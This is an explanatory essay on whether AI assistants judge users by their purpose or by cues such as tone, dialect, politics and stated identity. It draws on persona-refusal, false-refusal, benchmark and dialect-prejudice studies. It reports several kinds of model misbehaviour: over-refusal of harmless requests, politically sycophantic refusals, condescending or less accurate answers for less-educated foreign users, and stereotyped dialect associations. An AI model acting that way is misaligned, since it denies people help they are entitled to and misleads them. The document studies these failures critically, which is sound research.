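# Whether AI systems judge people by moral principle or by learned cues of attractiveness and trust

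## What it would mean for an AI system to judge by principle

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude constantly make small judgements about people. They answer one question about household chemicals and refuse the next, and they believe one user's explanation and doubt another's. Researchers study what produces these judgements. An assistant may respond to what people intend and do, which would be something like moral discernment. Or it may respond to features such as dialect, looks, politeness or reputation that happened to correlate with good or bad conduct in its training data. Both often produce the same behaviour, so telling them apart takes controlled experiments.

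Suppose two people ask an assistant how to get past a phone's lock screen. One writes that the phone belonged to her late mother, that she wants the photographs on it, and that she would be grateful for any help. The other types only "bypass lock screen on android". The assistant guides the courteous user through the steps and refuses the curt one.

The assistant may have judged the requests by their purpose. The courteous user gave a good reason for wanting to get into the phone, the curt user gave none, and people do steal phones. Or the assistant may have responded to courtesy, so that friendly wording made it more willing to help and the mention of the late mother made no difference. The two replies fit both explanations equally well, but other requests would distinguish them. An assistant that judges by purpose will help a bereaved daughter who writes in a hurry, and will refuse a charming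 man who mentions that the phone is his ex-girlfriend's and that she must not find out. An assistant that responds to courtesy will do the reverse. Thieves can easily learn to be polite to such an assistant, while brusque people with honest needs, or people writing in their third language, lose help that they ought to get.

### How training can instil a proxy

Developers train a language model, the kind of system underneath these assistants, in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, they run an enormous quantity of text through the model and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to each next piece of text. The text includes a great deal of what people write about one another, so a model that predicts it well has learned which sorts of people writers tend to praise and which they tend to suspect. Nobody has sorted the fair associations from the unfair ones.

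After pretraining, developers use feedback on the model's replies to turn it into an assistant. In a common version, human raters choose the better of two replies to the same request. A separate model, the reward model, then learns to predict those choices by giving each reply a numerical score r. The usual formula sets the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so equal scores mean an even chance and a two-point lead for A means a chance of about 88%. The developers then train the assistant to produce replies that score higher. Sometimes another AI system, following written guidelines, replaces the human raters.

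This procedure rewards an approved reply regardless of how the assistant arrived at it. When the assistant refuses a request and the refusal scores highly, training strengthens the computation that produced the refusal. That computation may have been an inference that the user wanted to hurt someone, or a response to the message being short and having no greeting. Training reinforces the use of any feature that predicts the approved answer, roughly in proportion to how often it does so. Surface features such as tone are also often easier to learn, because they are present in the text, while the user's purpose has to be inferred.

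A *cue* is any feature of a person, a text or a history that a system can react to, whether or not it matters morally, such as a spelling mistake, a smile, a job title or a criminal conviction. A *morally relevant fact* is one that bears on what should be done, such as a person's purpose or the harm an act would cause. *Principled judgement* changes when the morally relevant facts change, but not when only irrelevant cues do. A system can judge this way without stating a principle. A *proxy-driven preference* depends on a cue that accompanied the right answer in training, and not on the facts that made the answer right. An assistant has such a preference if it has learned to respond to the tone of a request instead of its purpose.

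These two are hard to tell apart because of *confounding*, which means that two features occur together in the data, so a system's behaviour cannot show which one it follows. In the phone example, the same message contained both courtesy and a good reason. The standard remedy is a *matched pair*, two inputs that differ in only one feature, which researchers use to measure that feature's effect. A matched pair for the phone example would keep the late mother and the photographs in both messages and change only the manners.

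### Tone and purpose in an invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show how large the problem can be without being noticed. Suppose an assistant learns from 200 requests, half of them malicious and half benign. The malicious users are curt and the benign users are courteous, with a few exceptions on each side.

| Training requests | Curt | Courteous |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 90 | 10 |
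| Benign | 10 | 90 |

A tone rule that refuses every curt request and grants every courteous one correctly refuses 90 malicious requests and grants 90 benign ones, but gets the 20 exceptions wrong, so it scores 180 out of 200, or 90%. A purpose rule, which refuses malicious requests and grants benign ones whatever their tone, gets all 200 right. A developer who saw a score of 90% on requests of the same kind might well conclude that the assistant had mostly learned to recognise malice and made occasional mistakes.

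Now test both rules on 200 new requests in which tone and purpose cross evenly, with 50 in each of the four cells. The tone rule is right about the 50 curt malicious requests and the 50 courteous benign ones and wrong about everything else. Its score falls to 50%, the same as tossing a coin. The purpose rule stays at 100%. Nothing about the assistant has changed between the two tests; the second one has simply removed the confounding. (One benchmark on inferring a person's values or style from their choices uses the same construction, tying two features together and then separating them.)

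Real systems are unlikely to follow only one of these rules. Suppose that an assistant judges by tone in 40% of cases, chosen at random, and by purpose in the other 60%. On the training mix it is right 96% of the time, because judging by tone gives the wrong answer in only a tenth of those 40%. On the crossed set it is right 80% of the time. Matched pairs show the dependence on tone more directly than either score. Among benign requests, the assistant refuses 40% of the curt ones and none of the courteous ones. Since purpose is the same throughout, that gap of 40 percentage points is the effect of tone. Most experiments on this subject report a gap of this kind, and a small gap is as informative as a large one.

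If the feedback is accurate, the 20 exceptions in the training set push the assistant toward the purpose rule, which earns more reward than the tone rule. But human raters dislike rudeness too. If they approve a refusal whenever a request is curt and approve help whenever it is courteous, the tone rule matches their judgments in all 200 cases and the purpose rule in only 180. Training would then move the assistant away from the purpose rule, even if it had started out following it, and more feedback from the same raters would move it further away.

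### When a cue is evidence

An AI system that judges people by principle must still rely on cues it can see or read, because nobody can observe a stranger's intentions directly. It should weigh each cue by how much evidence it gives about the matter being judged.

If a man applies to manage a pensioner's savings and a court has convicted him of defrauding two earlier clients, the conviction is evidence about what he may do with the money, and an AI assistant would be right to advise caution. If he also has a strong regional accent, the accent is evidence of where he grew up but not of whether he will steal. Either cue could lower the assistant's trust by the same amount, but only the conviction is a reason to lower it.

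In probability theory, a cue is evidence for a hypothesis if it turns up more often when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The ratio of those two frequencies, called the likelihood ratio, measures the strength of the evidence. In the invented training set, 90% of malicious requests and 10% of benign ones are curt, so curtness has a likelihood ratio of 9 as evidence of malice. Tone is therefore informative within that set, which makes it hard to dismiss as mere prejudice. Someone who could see only the tone of a message from the set would do best to judge by it.

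The correlation may still fail among the people the assistant meets later, or it may hold while the proportion of malicious requests differs. Half of the training requests are malicious. If only 1 in 100 real requests is malicious, and curtness keeps its likelihood ratio of 9, then 10,000 requests will include 90 curt malicious requests and 990 curt benign ones. An assistant that refuses curt requests would turn away 11 harmless people for every malicious one.

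The other failure is to keep using a weak cue after better information has arrived. Tone was useful only as a hint about purpose. Once the message makes the purpose plain, an assistant that still treats the curt daughter worse than the courteous one is no longer using tone as evidence. A good cue can also become a bad one when applied to an unrelated question. The man's conviction for fraud should count heavily when he wants access to someone's savings, but not at all when he wants a recipe for bread.

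Many cases fall in between, including those involving a user's age. If a user mentions that she is thirteen, her age affects whether a crash diet or a meeting with an online acquaintance would harm her, so an assistant that answers her differently from an adult may be responding to a relevant fact. Her age has much less to do with whether she is telling the truth about being bullied. An assistant may also have only guessed her age from spelling and slang, which are weak cues for a relevant fact and will lead it to treat some adults as children. One therefore cannot interpret a difference in refusal rates between thirteen-year-olds and forty-year-olds without knowing what they asked for.

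Tone can be morally relevant in some requests and not in others. Brusqueness towards the assistant matters little, but fury at a named neighbour, in a request for that neighbour's address, is good evidence of what the user may intend. Researchers who build matched pairs have to decide which differences of wording are manner and which are content, and that decision is partly a moral one. People who disagree about whether age or anger matters in a particular case will also disagree about whether a gap in refusals reflects good sense or bias.

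### The right act for the wrong reason

Philosophers have long written about people who do the right thing for reasons that have little to do with its being right. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant held that a good will is good because of its willing, not because of what it achieves. His example is a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant does not deny that the shopkeeper acts rightly, but he gives him no particular moral credit for it.

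In *Moral Worth* (2002), the philosopher Nomy Arpaly uses the shopkeeper to distinguish an action's moral desirability, which is whether it is right and how right, from its moral worth, which is how much praise or blame the agent deserves for it. If two people give the same sum to Oxfam, one from compassion and the other on her accountant's advice, the gifts are equally desirable, but the givers don't deserve equal praise. Arpaly holds that a person who does the right thing deserves praise when she does it for "the reasons making it right". The shopkeeper charges fair prices for the sake of profit, which is not what makes fair pricing right.

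The shopkeeper would cheat if cheating paid, but Arpaly argues that his unreliability is not the only problem. Even if an invisible hand made the profit motive produce right actions every time, she says, his fairness would still be accidental. She compares him to a reader who picks up *Lolita* for the scandal and happens to read a fine novel. The corresponding case for an AI system would be a world in which people were polite exactly when their purposes were good. No one could use a test set from that world to distinguish the tone rule from the purpose rule, and no user would suffer from the confusion, though the two rules would still depend on different things. In the actual world, rude people often have good purposes, so experiments can distinguish the two rules, and a system that follows the tone rule can harm people.

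Wanting to do right is also not enough to make someone judge by the right principle. Arpaly describes Ron, an extremist who believes that killing is not wrong in general but that killing a fellow Jew is. He would like to kill Tamara but refrains because she is Jewish and he wants to do what is right. His conclusion is correct and his moral concern is sincere, but Tamara's ethnicity is not what makes killing her wrong, and he would no longer refrain if he learned that she was not Jewish. An AI system that judged as Ron does would answer this case correctly but fail a matched pair in which only Tamara's ethnicity differed.

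Huckleberry Finn is the opposite case. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck helps Jim to escape from slavery while believing, as everyone around him does, that helping a slave to escape is theft. He thinks it over, finds no excuse, and resolves to turn Jim in. When the chance comes he cannot do it, and he puts this down to weakness. Arpaly argues that if some primitive mechanism stopped him, like the human tendency to favour animals with big eyes and infantile features, then Huck did not act for a reason and earns no credit. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett's reading is close to this, since he takes Huck to be merely soft-hearted. Arpaly prefers a reading in which Huck, after days of talking with Jim on the raft, has come to perceive him as a person like himself, without ever putting that conclusion into words. Jim's personhood makes it right to help him, and also makes Huck reluctant to betray him.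 So Huck responds to the right reason, though he could not state it and the principles he can state all support turning Jim in.

One objection to praising Huck is that he is only blameless for lacking the belief that he should help Jim, which falls short of being praiseworthy. Philosophers also dispute whether credit comes from caring about morality as such or from caring about the things that make acts right, such as people's wellbeing and autonomy. Arpaly's later paper, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, discusses the increasingly popular view that either kind of concern is enough, and its title indicates that she rejects it. A study of AI systems can leave most of this aside. The part of Arpaly's account that an experimenter can test is which features of a situation a language model's verdicts depend on, and this is a separate question from whether the model deserves praise or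 has a will that could be good.

The standard that carries over to AI systems is responsiveness to reasons. A system's verdict should change when a fact that makes an act right or wrong changes, and stay the same when only something like Tamara's ethnicity or a user's manners changes. The standard does not require a fluent explanation. Ron can explain himself but gets the reason wrong, and Huck gets it right despite reasoning badly. A language model was trained on far more moral argument than either of them has read and can imitate it, so an impressive paragraph about fairness after a refusal is weak evidence about what caused the refusal.

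Arpaly distinguishes two failures of responsiveness. Some people cannot perceive a moral consideration, like a parent who never grasps what could be wrong with running her adult son's life. Others perceive it but are not moved by it very much, like a woman who knows that she promised to return a friend's book but stays in because it is cold. Similarly, an assistant that helps a polite stalker might have missed the purpose of the request, or might have recognized it and let the politeness outweigh it. The reply would look the same either way, but in the first case the assistant needs to get better at detecting harm, and in the second it needs different priorities.

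### The same dispute about infants

Developmental psychologists have had a similar argument about infants. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007), in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants*, showed infants of 6 and 10 months a wooden character that tried and failed to climb a hill. A helper pushed the climber up and a hinderer pushed it down. Most infants then reached for the helper, which the experimenters took as a sign that babies evaluate others by how they treat third parties. Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, pointed out that the climber bounced at the top after being helped, and that infants may simply like bouncing. They tested three groups of 16 infants, all 10 months old. When the climber bounced at the top, 12 of 16 chose the helper; when it bounced at the bottom, after the hinderer's push, 12 of 16 chose the hinderer; and when it bounced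 in both places, the choices split 8 to 8. Later, 37 laboratories ran a coordinated replication, ManyBabies 4, using a single method that had previously shown a preference for helpers, but the results did not support the hypothesis that infants prefer them. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, a review co-written by Hamlin, say it was hard to tell whether the problem was the phenomenon, the chosen method or something else, such as the pandemic. The question remains open, since *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) reports a successful replication that used a different scenario and measured looking time instead of reaching.

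Hamlin's reply to the bouncing explanation shows that a pair of stimuli meant to differ in one feature can easily differ in others. *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015) points out that the videos Scarf and colleagues made differed from the originals in more than the bounce. The original climber had eyes fixed on the top of the hill and slowed down as though struggling, while the new climber had loose pupils that rolled downhill and moved at a steady, fast pace. Infants watching the new videos might not have been able to tell that the climber wanted to go up, in which case they would not have seen anyone helping or hindering. Hamlin showed each set of videos to 24 infants, using only versions in which the climber bounced at the top after being helped. With the original videos, 20 of 24 chose the helper, and with the new ones, 9 of 24 did. Bouncing could not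 account for that difference, because it was present in both sets. The result does not isolate the effect of gaze, since the climbers' speeds also differed. A second experiment varied gaze and bouncing in new videos, and Hamlin reports that the two experiments together favour the social explanation.

An experimenter who rewrites a courteous request to an AI assistant as a curt one runs the same risk. Along with the pleasantries, the shorter version often loses the sentence that explained why the user wanted the information. If the assistant then refuses, the experimenter can't tell whether it reacted to the missing courtesy or the missing explanation.

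## Refusals that depend on who is asking

An experimenter can keep a request the same and change only who seems to be asking by putting different introductions in front of it. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024) reports an early and very large test of this kind on GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT.

### The Chargers experiment

Each conversation opened with a *persona*, a short self-description of an imaginary user. For example, Sarah is a conservative who wants lower taxes, Maya is a 14-year-old who draws and reads novels, and Ryan never misses a Los Angeles Chargers game. The personas covered liberals and conservatives, men and women, four ethnic groups, three age bands and fans of every team in the National Football League (NFL). Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write five personas for each identity in a single message, and threw out sets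 that were too uniform or politically fringe.

The persona then made a request. Forty-five of the requests sought information that OpenAI's usage policies restrict, such as how to make a fake online account look legitimate. Thirty asked for a left-leaning policy or argument, and 30 for a right-leaning one. The experimenters kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for at least one of 22 sample personas but not for all of them, because a request that is always refused or always answered can't be used to measure a persona's influence. The refusal rates therefore apply to borderline requests and are much higher than an ordinary user would encounter.

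The experiment involved more than 225,000 requests, so two automatic classifiers labelled the replies. GPT-4o, a newer model, classified each reply by whether it answered the question. Replies that changed the subject counted as refusals, such as telling someone who wanted to cheat on an exam to study harder. A stricter classifier detected only stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Teenage personas received the fewest stock refusals because GPT-3.5 tended to steer them gently towards another topic. Counting only stock phrases would therefore have made the model look unusually lenient with minors.

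GPT-3.5 refused political requests much more often when they conflicted with the persona's ideology. It refused right-leaning requests 44% of the time when the persona was conservative and 76% of the time when it was liberal. For left-leaning requests, the rates were 68% for conservatives and 40% for liberals. When personas asked for a policy of arming all teachers and school staff, the model refused the liberals 37 times out of 50 and never refused the conservatives. When they asked for a policy of disarming all police officers, it refused the liberals 20 times out of 50 and the conservatives 49 times. Li and colleagues describe this as *sycophancy*, the tendency of language models to fit their replies to the user's apparent views. Ideology made no significant overall difference to how often GPT-3.5 refused requests for restricted information, so the political results don't simply reflect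 a general tendency to refuse one side more.

A plan to arm teachers carries the same risks whoever asks for it, so the user's politics are an irrelevant cue. Refusing a liberal user provides neither the plan nor the critique of it that they may have wanted instead.

GPT-3.5 also refused restricted information to women more often than to men, and refused it least often to people aged 55 to 64. It refused Asian-American personas more often than those of other ethnic groups for all three kinds of request. It refused right-leaning requests more often when they came from teenagers or women, as it did with declared liberals.

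### Measuring the politics a model infers

To test whether GPT-3.5 was treating some groups as if they had declared a political side, Li and colleagues devised a score called guardrail conservatism, "guardrail" being their word for whatever produces the refusals. The calculation has four steps:

- For each persona, list its refusal rate on every request, political or not.
- Average the lists of the conservative personas into a typical conservative profile, and those of the liberal personas into a typical liberal profile.
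- Correlate the persona's list with each profile. The Pearson correlation, ρ, runs from −1 to 1 and is high when two lists rise and fall together.
- Subtract the liberal correlation from the conservative one, and average the result over the personas that share an identity.

The score of an identity Q is the average of ρ(r_q, r_C) − ρ(r_q, r_L) over its personas q, where r_q is the persona's list and r_C and r_L are the conservative and liberal profiles. A persona whose list correlates at 0.5 with the conservative profile and 0.7 with the liberal one scores −0.2. Because a correlation ignores the overall level of a list, the score depends on which requests the model refuses, not how many. If the model refused a persona ten points more often on every request, the persona's score would stay the same.

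The scores followed American voting patterns. They rose with age, were higher for men than for women, and among the ethnic groups were highest for White personas and lowest for Black personas. The one Cuban-American persona scored −0.05, while the other four Latino personas scored between −0.21 and −0.28. Cuban-Americans are also the Latino group that leans Republican, so the difference is suggestive, though it rests on a single persona.

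The same pattern was weaker for football fans. Across the NFL, the conservatism of a team's real fanbase correlated at 0.42 with the guardrail conservatism of its fan personas (p = 0.02), so fanbase politics accounts for about 18% of the variation between teams. It doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 refused Chargers fans most often in every category. Compared with Philadelphia Eagles fans, it refused them 5% more often for restricted information, 7% more often for right-leaning requests and 10% more often for left-leaning ones. If GPT-3.5 had merely treated Chargers fans as conservatives, it would have refused fewer of their right-leaning requests. Li and colleagues mention the team's city, name and fanbase as possible sources of the effect, but did not test them.

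### Which findings survive the objections

GPT-3.5 wrote the personas, so the biographies usefully include whatever the model associates with each group, but they are not matched pairs. Only the women explicitly mention their gender, with phrases like "as a woman". The Asian-American and Latino personas consistently name the country their families came from, while the Black and White ones may not. The gender gap could therefore come from mentioning gender at all, and the Asian-American gap could come from foreign origin.

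*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) controlled the introduction much more tightly. The user was always a male sales executive who called himself Black, White or Singaporean, and he asked for help completing the same sentences about race, gender, religion and politics. On two small models with publicly available weights, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, stating a Black identity raised the refusal rate, whereas signalling identity through dialect alone brought it close to zero. A stated identity can change refusals even when everything else in the introduction stays fixed, but this does not confirm the particular gaps reported in the GPT-3.5 study.

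Random differences between biographies are a more serious problem for some of those gaps. Li and colleagues compared two sets of Black personas with each other, and did the same with two sets of White personas. Sets for the same identity got significantly different treatment on requests for restricted information, but not on political requests. The gender, age and ethnicity gaps in restricted information were each measured with a single set of five biographies per group, so incidental details such as a hobby or a job might have produced them.

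The gap between Chargers and Eagles fans is even weaker evidence. The Chargers were singled out for having the most refusals in the league, and the highest of many noisy averages is likely to be high partly by luck. They had the most refusals in all three categories, but all the requests used the same five biographies, so an odd phrase in one of them could have affected every category. The correlation of 0.42 is less vulnerable to these problems because it uses every team. The evidence for an effect of declared ideology is the strongest, because that effect is far larger than these gaps and runs in opposite directions for left- and right-leaning requests.

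Child protection does not fully explain the age gap, though a model should be careful with children and one of the restricted requests asked about extreme weight loss. GPT-3.5 did not refuse restricted information to teenagers significantly more often than to people aged 35 to 44. It refused the oldest group less often than either, and protecting children can't justify telling a man of 55 more than a man of 36. The two younger groups did differ in which requests the model refused, so the averages may hide some sensible caution. Protection also doesn't explain why teenagers met more refusals for right-leaning arguments when age made no significant difference for left-leaning ones.

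Models sometimes give the protection of minors as their reason for refusing. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B answer a survey about abortion in the role of 627 different women, and in some refusals it wrote that the request involved a minor. The model refused 75% of the personas whose race was listed as "Other" and 8.1% of the White personas. The stated reason does not explain this difference unless the personas in the first group were very young.

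### False refusals and newer models

A *false refusal* occurs when a model refuses a safe request, often because the request superficially resembles a dangerous one or mentions a sensitive topic. In *No for Some, Yes for Others*, Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) examined how much personas contribute to false refusals compared with other experimental choices. They tested 16 small and medium-sized open models with 15 personas, three tasks and nine wordings. They typically asked a model whether a Black person, or a Muslim, would classify some text as offensive, so the experiment measures how models react to the mention of an identity rather than to the identity of the user.

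Testing every combination of model, task, persona and wording would have taken too long, so the experimenters sampled combinations at random and ranked the four factors by their effect on refusals. For each factor, they fixed one value at a time, measured how far the refusal rate differed from the overall rate, and averaged those differences. The choice of model had the largest effect, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. On average, models refused 14.7% of the time when asked to judge offensiveness, 5.6% when asked to judge politeness and 1.4% when asked whether one sentence logically follows from another. Black personas drew the most refusals and White personas the second most, which suggests that many models were reacting to any mention of race.

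Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overestimated persona effects, which seems right for many newer models. On the offensiveness task, Llama2-13B refused 87% of the time and the later Llama3.2-3B only 0.1%. Newer Qwen models also refused less than older ones. But refusals rose in Google's Gemma models, from 0.2% for Gemma-7B to 13.2% for Gemma2-9B. Almost all of Gemma2-9B's refusals disappeared when the prompt named no persona, so a persona effect that looks modest across 16 models can still account for nearly all of one model's refusals.

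Larger commercial models still produce false refusals. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts about demographic groups in English but none of their Swahili translations. More than 60% of the refusals concerned race or ethnicity. Google's Gemini refused no prompts in either language. Because translation preserves a prompt's meaning, GPT-5.2 was probably reacting to particular English words.

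Refusals can also vary by chance. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) submitted each request to alter a photograph five times under identical conditions. Gemini was mostly consistent, but GPT sometimes refused and sometimes complied with the same request. A single refusal of one user and a single answer to another are therefore weak evidence of discrimination. The GPT-3.5 study is less affected by chance because it repeated each request 50 times for each identity.

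Models newer than GPT-3.5 still show this political sycophancy, at least in the content of their answers. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) gave ten models survey questions on contentious issues along with 2,700 user biographies that combined ideology, race, gender, age and education. Every model with enough usable answers moved towards liberal positions for liberal users and towards conservative positions for conservative users. Stated ideology had a much larger effect than any other attribute.

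### Users with less schooling or weaker English

A user's education and fluency can affect whether a model answers, even when the question is plainly harmless. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short biographies in front of 1,000 multiple-choice questions from science exams and 817 on common misconceptions. The table gives the percentage of questions each model declined to answer.

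| Introduction | Claude Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| American, highly educated | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| American, less educated | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
| Foreign, highly educated | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Foreign, less educated | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Only Claude Opus, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, showed a clear problem. A user's limited schooling or foreign origin alone didn't raise its refusals much, but the two together roughly tripled them. It declined to tell a less educated foreign user on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, and suggested a subject closer to his interests, such as fishing, but it answered the same question correctly for the other users. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also checked responses by hand and found condescending or mocking language, some of it in imitation broken English, in 44% of those to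 less educated users, compared with less than 1% of those to highly educated users.

Accuracy fell as well. One comparison used pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and very similar language but different levels of education. Claude Opus answered 94.8% of the science questions correctly for the educated Iranian and 69.3% for the less educated one. Schooling had no consistent effect on Llama 3-8B in these pairs. Its score on the same questions fell from 88.7% without a biography to 67.4% for a highly educated American and 74.3% for a less educated one. For the Iranians, it scored higher with the educated one (77.0%) than with the less educated one (66.0%). Some biographies didn't lower its score at all, and with six adapted from those of real PhD students it got between 89% and 91%.

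The user biographies were often crude, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that such caricatures may exaggerate the results. One less educated user, Alexei, comes from a small Russian village, fishes, mends old cars and writes in broken English. In some replies, Claude wrote that a question was outside the user's life experience and that it did not want to mislead him. A model can reasonably explain something more simply to a less educated user, but a lack of schooling does not justify withholding an answer that it gives to everyone else.

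### When only the purpose changes

A model that ignored everything about its users, including what they meant to do, would pass all these persona tests. Principled judgement also requires the model to respond differently when the purpose is different. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, with 115 sets of prompts, each presenting one task with three purposes. The benign version is clearly harmless, the malicious version is clearly harmful, and the *dual-use* version could be either. A set based on the locked phone would have a daughter asking about her late mother's phone, a user who gives no reason, and a man who wants to read his ex-girlfriend's messages. The model should help fully with the first, help carefully with the second, and refuse or redirect the third.

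GPT-5.4 wrote the prompts under instructions to keep the subject, kind of help, level of detail and difficulty the same within each set. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them, and four human annotators then confirmed that the prompts in each set shared a topic and almost always had the intended purpose. The three-way division comes from *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), which acknowledges that purpose is sometimes a matter of opinion. For example, either a security student or an intruder could write "Exploit this buffer overflow".

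Uppaal and colleagues score safety in two ways. Mean Safety is the share of all replies that are safe, while Triplet Safety is the share of sets in which all three replies are safe. Suppose two models each give three unsafe replies across three sets, so both have a Mean Safety of 67%. A model whose unsafe replies are all in one set has a Triplet Safety of 67%, while a model with one unsafe reply in each set has a Triplet Safety of zero. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar Mean Safety, but GPT-5.4 had higher Triplet Safety, so its failures were concentrated in fewer sets.

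Neither score shows that a model distinguishes requests by their purpose, because a model that refused everything would get 100% on both. The benchmark therefore also reports utility, a helpfulness score from 0 to 1 that is zero whenever the reply is unsafe. GPT-5.4 had the highest average utility, 0.56, and the mean over 20 models was 0.42. These figures understate performance if a flat refusal scores zero for helpfulness, because a model that helped perfectly with the benign and dual-use requests and refused the malicious ones would then score only 0.67.

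Models rarely lost marks on benign requests. They had more trouble with dual-use requests, mostly because they gave unsafe detail, and their average utility there was 0.48. Keeping answers general did not reliably help. Graders judged 58% of the high-level answers to dual-use requests unsafe, compared with 19% of the answers in which a model first turned the request into a safer task and then answered that task concretely.

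The benchmark also includes four paraphrases of each dual-use request, which leave its purpose just as unclear. On average, models replied safely to all five versions in 53% of the sets, unsafely to all five in 21%, and with a mix of the two in 25%. Some of this inconsistency may be due to chance, because many of the models ran with settings that allow random variation. Even so, models that respond only to purpose should not change their behaviour so often when only the wording changes.

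Uppaal and colleagues then tried to separate the two failures that Arpaly distinguishes, missing a moral consideration and noticing it without acting on it. They showed each model the dual-use requests it had answered unsafely and asked whether the right response was full help, limited help or refusal. They counted a choice of full help as a failure to detect the risk, and either of the other choices as a failure to act on a risk the model could recognise. Both kinds were common, and GPT-5.4's failures were more often of the second kind. The test may overstate what a model noticed the first time, because being asked how to handle a request is a hint that something may be wrong with it. Readings of the model's internal activity would be more direct evidence.

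The grading also has weaknesses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored all the replies, including its own, and GPT-5.4 came first on prompts that it had written. Human annotators rated a sample of one Llama model's replies to dual-use requests as more harmful than the automatic grader did, by 0.71 points on a scale from 0 to 3. The true rate of unsafe answers to ambiguous requests may therefore be higher than reported.

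## Judging a speaker's character from dialect

Most users in the refusal experiments said who they were. People more often reveal their background through how they write, and a model can react to that even when nobody names a group. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models judge a writer differently when the text is in African American English (AAE) instead of Standardized American English (SAE). AAE, also known as African American Vernacular English, is a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved African Americans. It has its own grammar, in which "she be drinking" means that she usually drinks, not that she is drinking now.

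### One speaker, two guises

The method comes from a 1960 experiment on human listeners in Montreal, in which the psychologist Wallace Lambert and three colleagues recorded four bilingual men reading the same philosophical passage in French and in English (Soukup, *On matching speaker (dis)guises*). Listeners then judged the speaker in each recording. Because every man read both versions, a difference between the ratings of his two "guises" could not be due to his voice or to the content of the passage. Laur (2016), in *Evaluational reactions to spoken French and English in Montreal*, notes that the technique reveals people's reactions without asking for their opinions directly. People may give the answers they think are acceptable on a questionnaire, and Tucker and Lambert (1968), in *Judging Personality from Language Usage*, reported that matched guises seemed to bring out more personal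 reactions.

Dialects of a single language have similar effects. In an experiment that Hofmann and colleagues cite, listeners judged a Black speaker giving an alibi to be more criminal and less trustworthy when the alibi was in AAE than when it was in SAE. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) describes a field experiment in which one speaker telephoned the same landlords in three dialects. In mostly white neighbourhoods, calls in AAE and Chicano English led to substantially fewer appointments than calls in SAE.

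### Matched guise probing

Hofmann and colleagues replaced the listener with a language model and the recording with a tweet, and called the method *matched guise probing*. They put a text into an unfinished sentence, such as "A person who says [the text] tends to be", and measured the probability the model gave to each of 37 adjectives, including "lazy" and "intelligent", as the next word. They did this without asking the model to judge anyone, then repeated it with the text in the other dialect. One pair begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in AAE and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" in SAE.

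For an adjective x and n pairs of texts, the association score is

q(x) = (1/n) Σ log [ p(x | AAE text) / p(x | SAE text) ]

where p(x | text) is the probability of the adjective after a prompt containing that text, and the sum runs over the pairs. A positive score means that the model links the adjective more with AAE. It makes no difference whether the adjective is a common or a rare word, because its general frequency cancels out of the ratio.

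Suppose, with invented numbers, that "lazy" has a probability of 0.030 after the AAE version of one tweet and 0.020 after the SAE version. For a second tweet the probabilities are 0.012 and 0.010, and for a third they are 0.009 and 0.010. The AAE-to-SAE ratios are 1.5, 1.2 and 0.9, and their natural logarithms are 0.41, 0.18 and −0.11. The logarithms average 0.16, which means AAE makes "lazy" about 17% more probable on average, although it makes the word less probable for the third tweet.

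Hofmann and colleagues ran the probe on two kinds of text. In the meaning-matched setting, they used 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE translations, so that only the dialect should differ within a pair. In the non-meaning-matched setting, they used 2,000 unrelated tweets, half in each dialect, averaged the probabilities for each dialect and took the logarithm of the ratio of the two averages. The unrelated tweets are closer to real life, where dialect and topic go together. An employer who used a model to screen applicants' social media, for example, would be comparing people who had written about different things. But with unrelated tweets, a difference in the model's judgements may come from the content, which could be a fair reason for it.

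Even there the translations are imperfect. One renders "finna", which means "about to", as "finally", and another replaces the n-word with "guy". For a cleaner test, Hofmann and colleagues tried eight features of AAE separately, using pairs of phrases as short as "she finna help" and "she's gonna help". All eight evoked racial stereotypes on average in the three models they used for this test.

### Adjectives, jobs and verdicts

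The full study covered 12 versions of five models: GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained with human feedback. The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies begun in 1933 in which Americans picked words from a list to describe ethnic groups. GPT-2 and RoBERTa linked AAE most strongly with "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". GPT-4's top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The smallest version of T5 was more balanced, with "faithful" and "loyal" among its top five.

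The models' rankings most closely matched how people described African Americans in the 1930s, and Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the models' stereotypes are more negative than any that experiments have recorded in humans. That comparison is uneven because the people in the Princeton studies knew they were describing a racial group and could soften their answers, whereas the models were given only a tweet. It would be fairer to compare the models with human listeners in a matched guise experiment.

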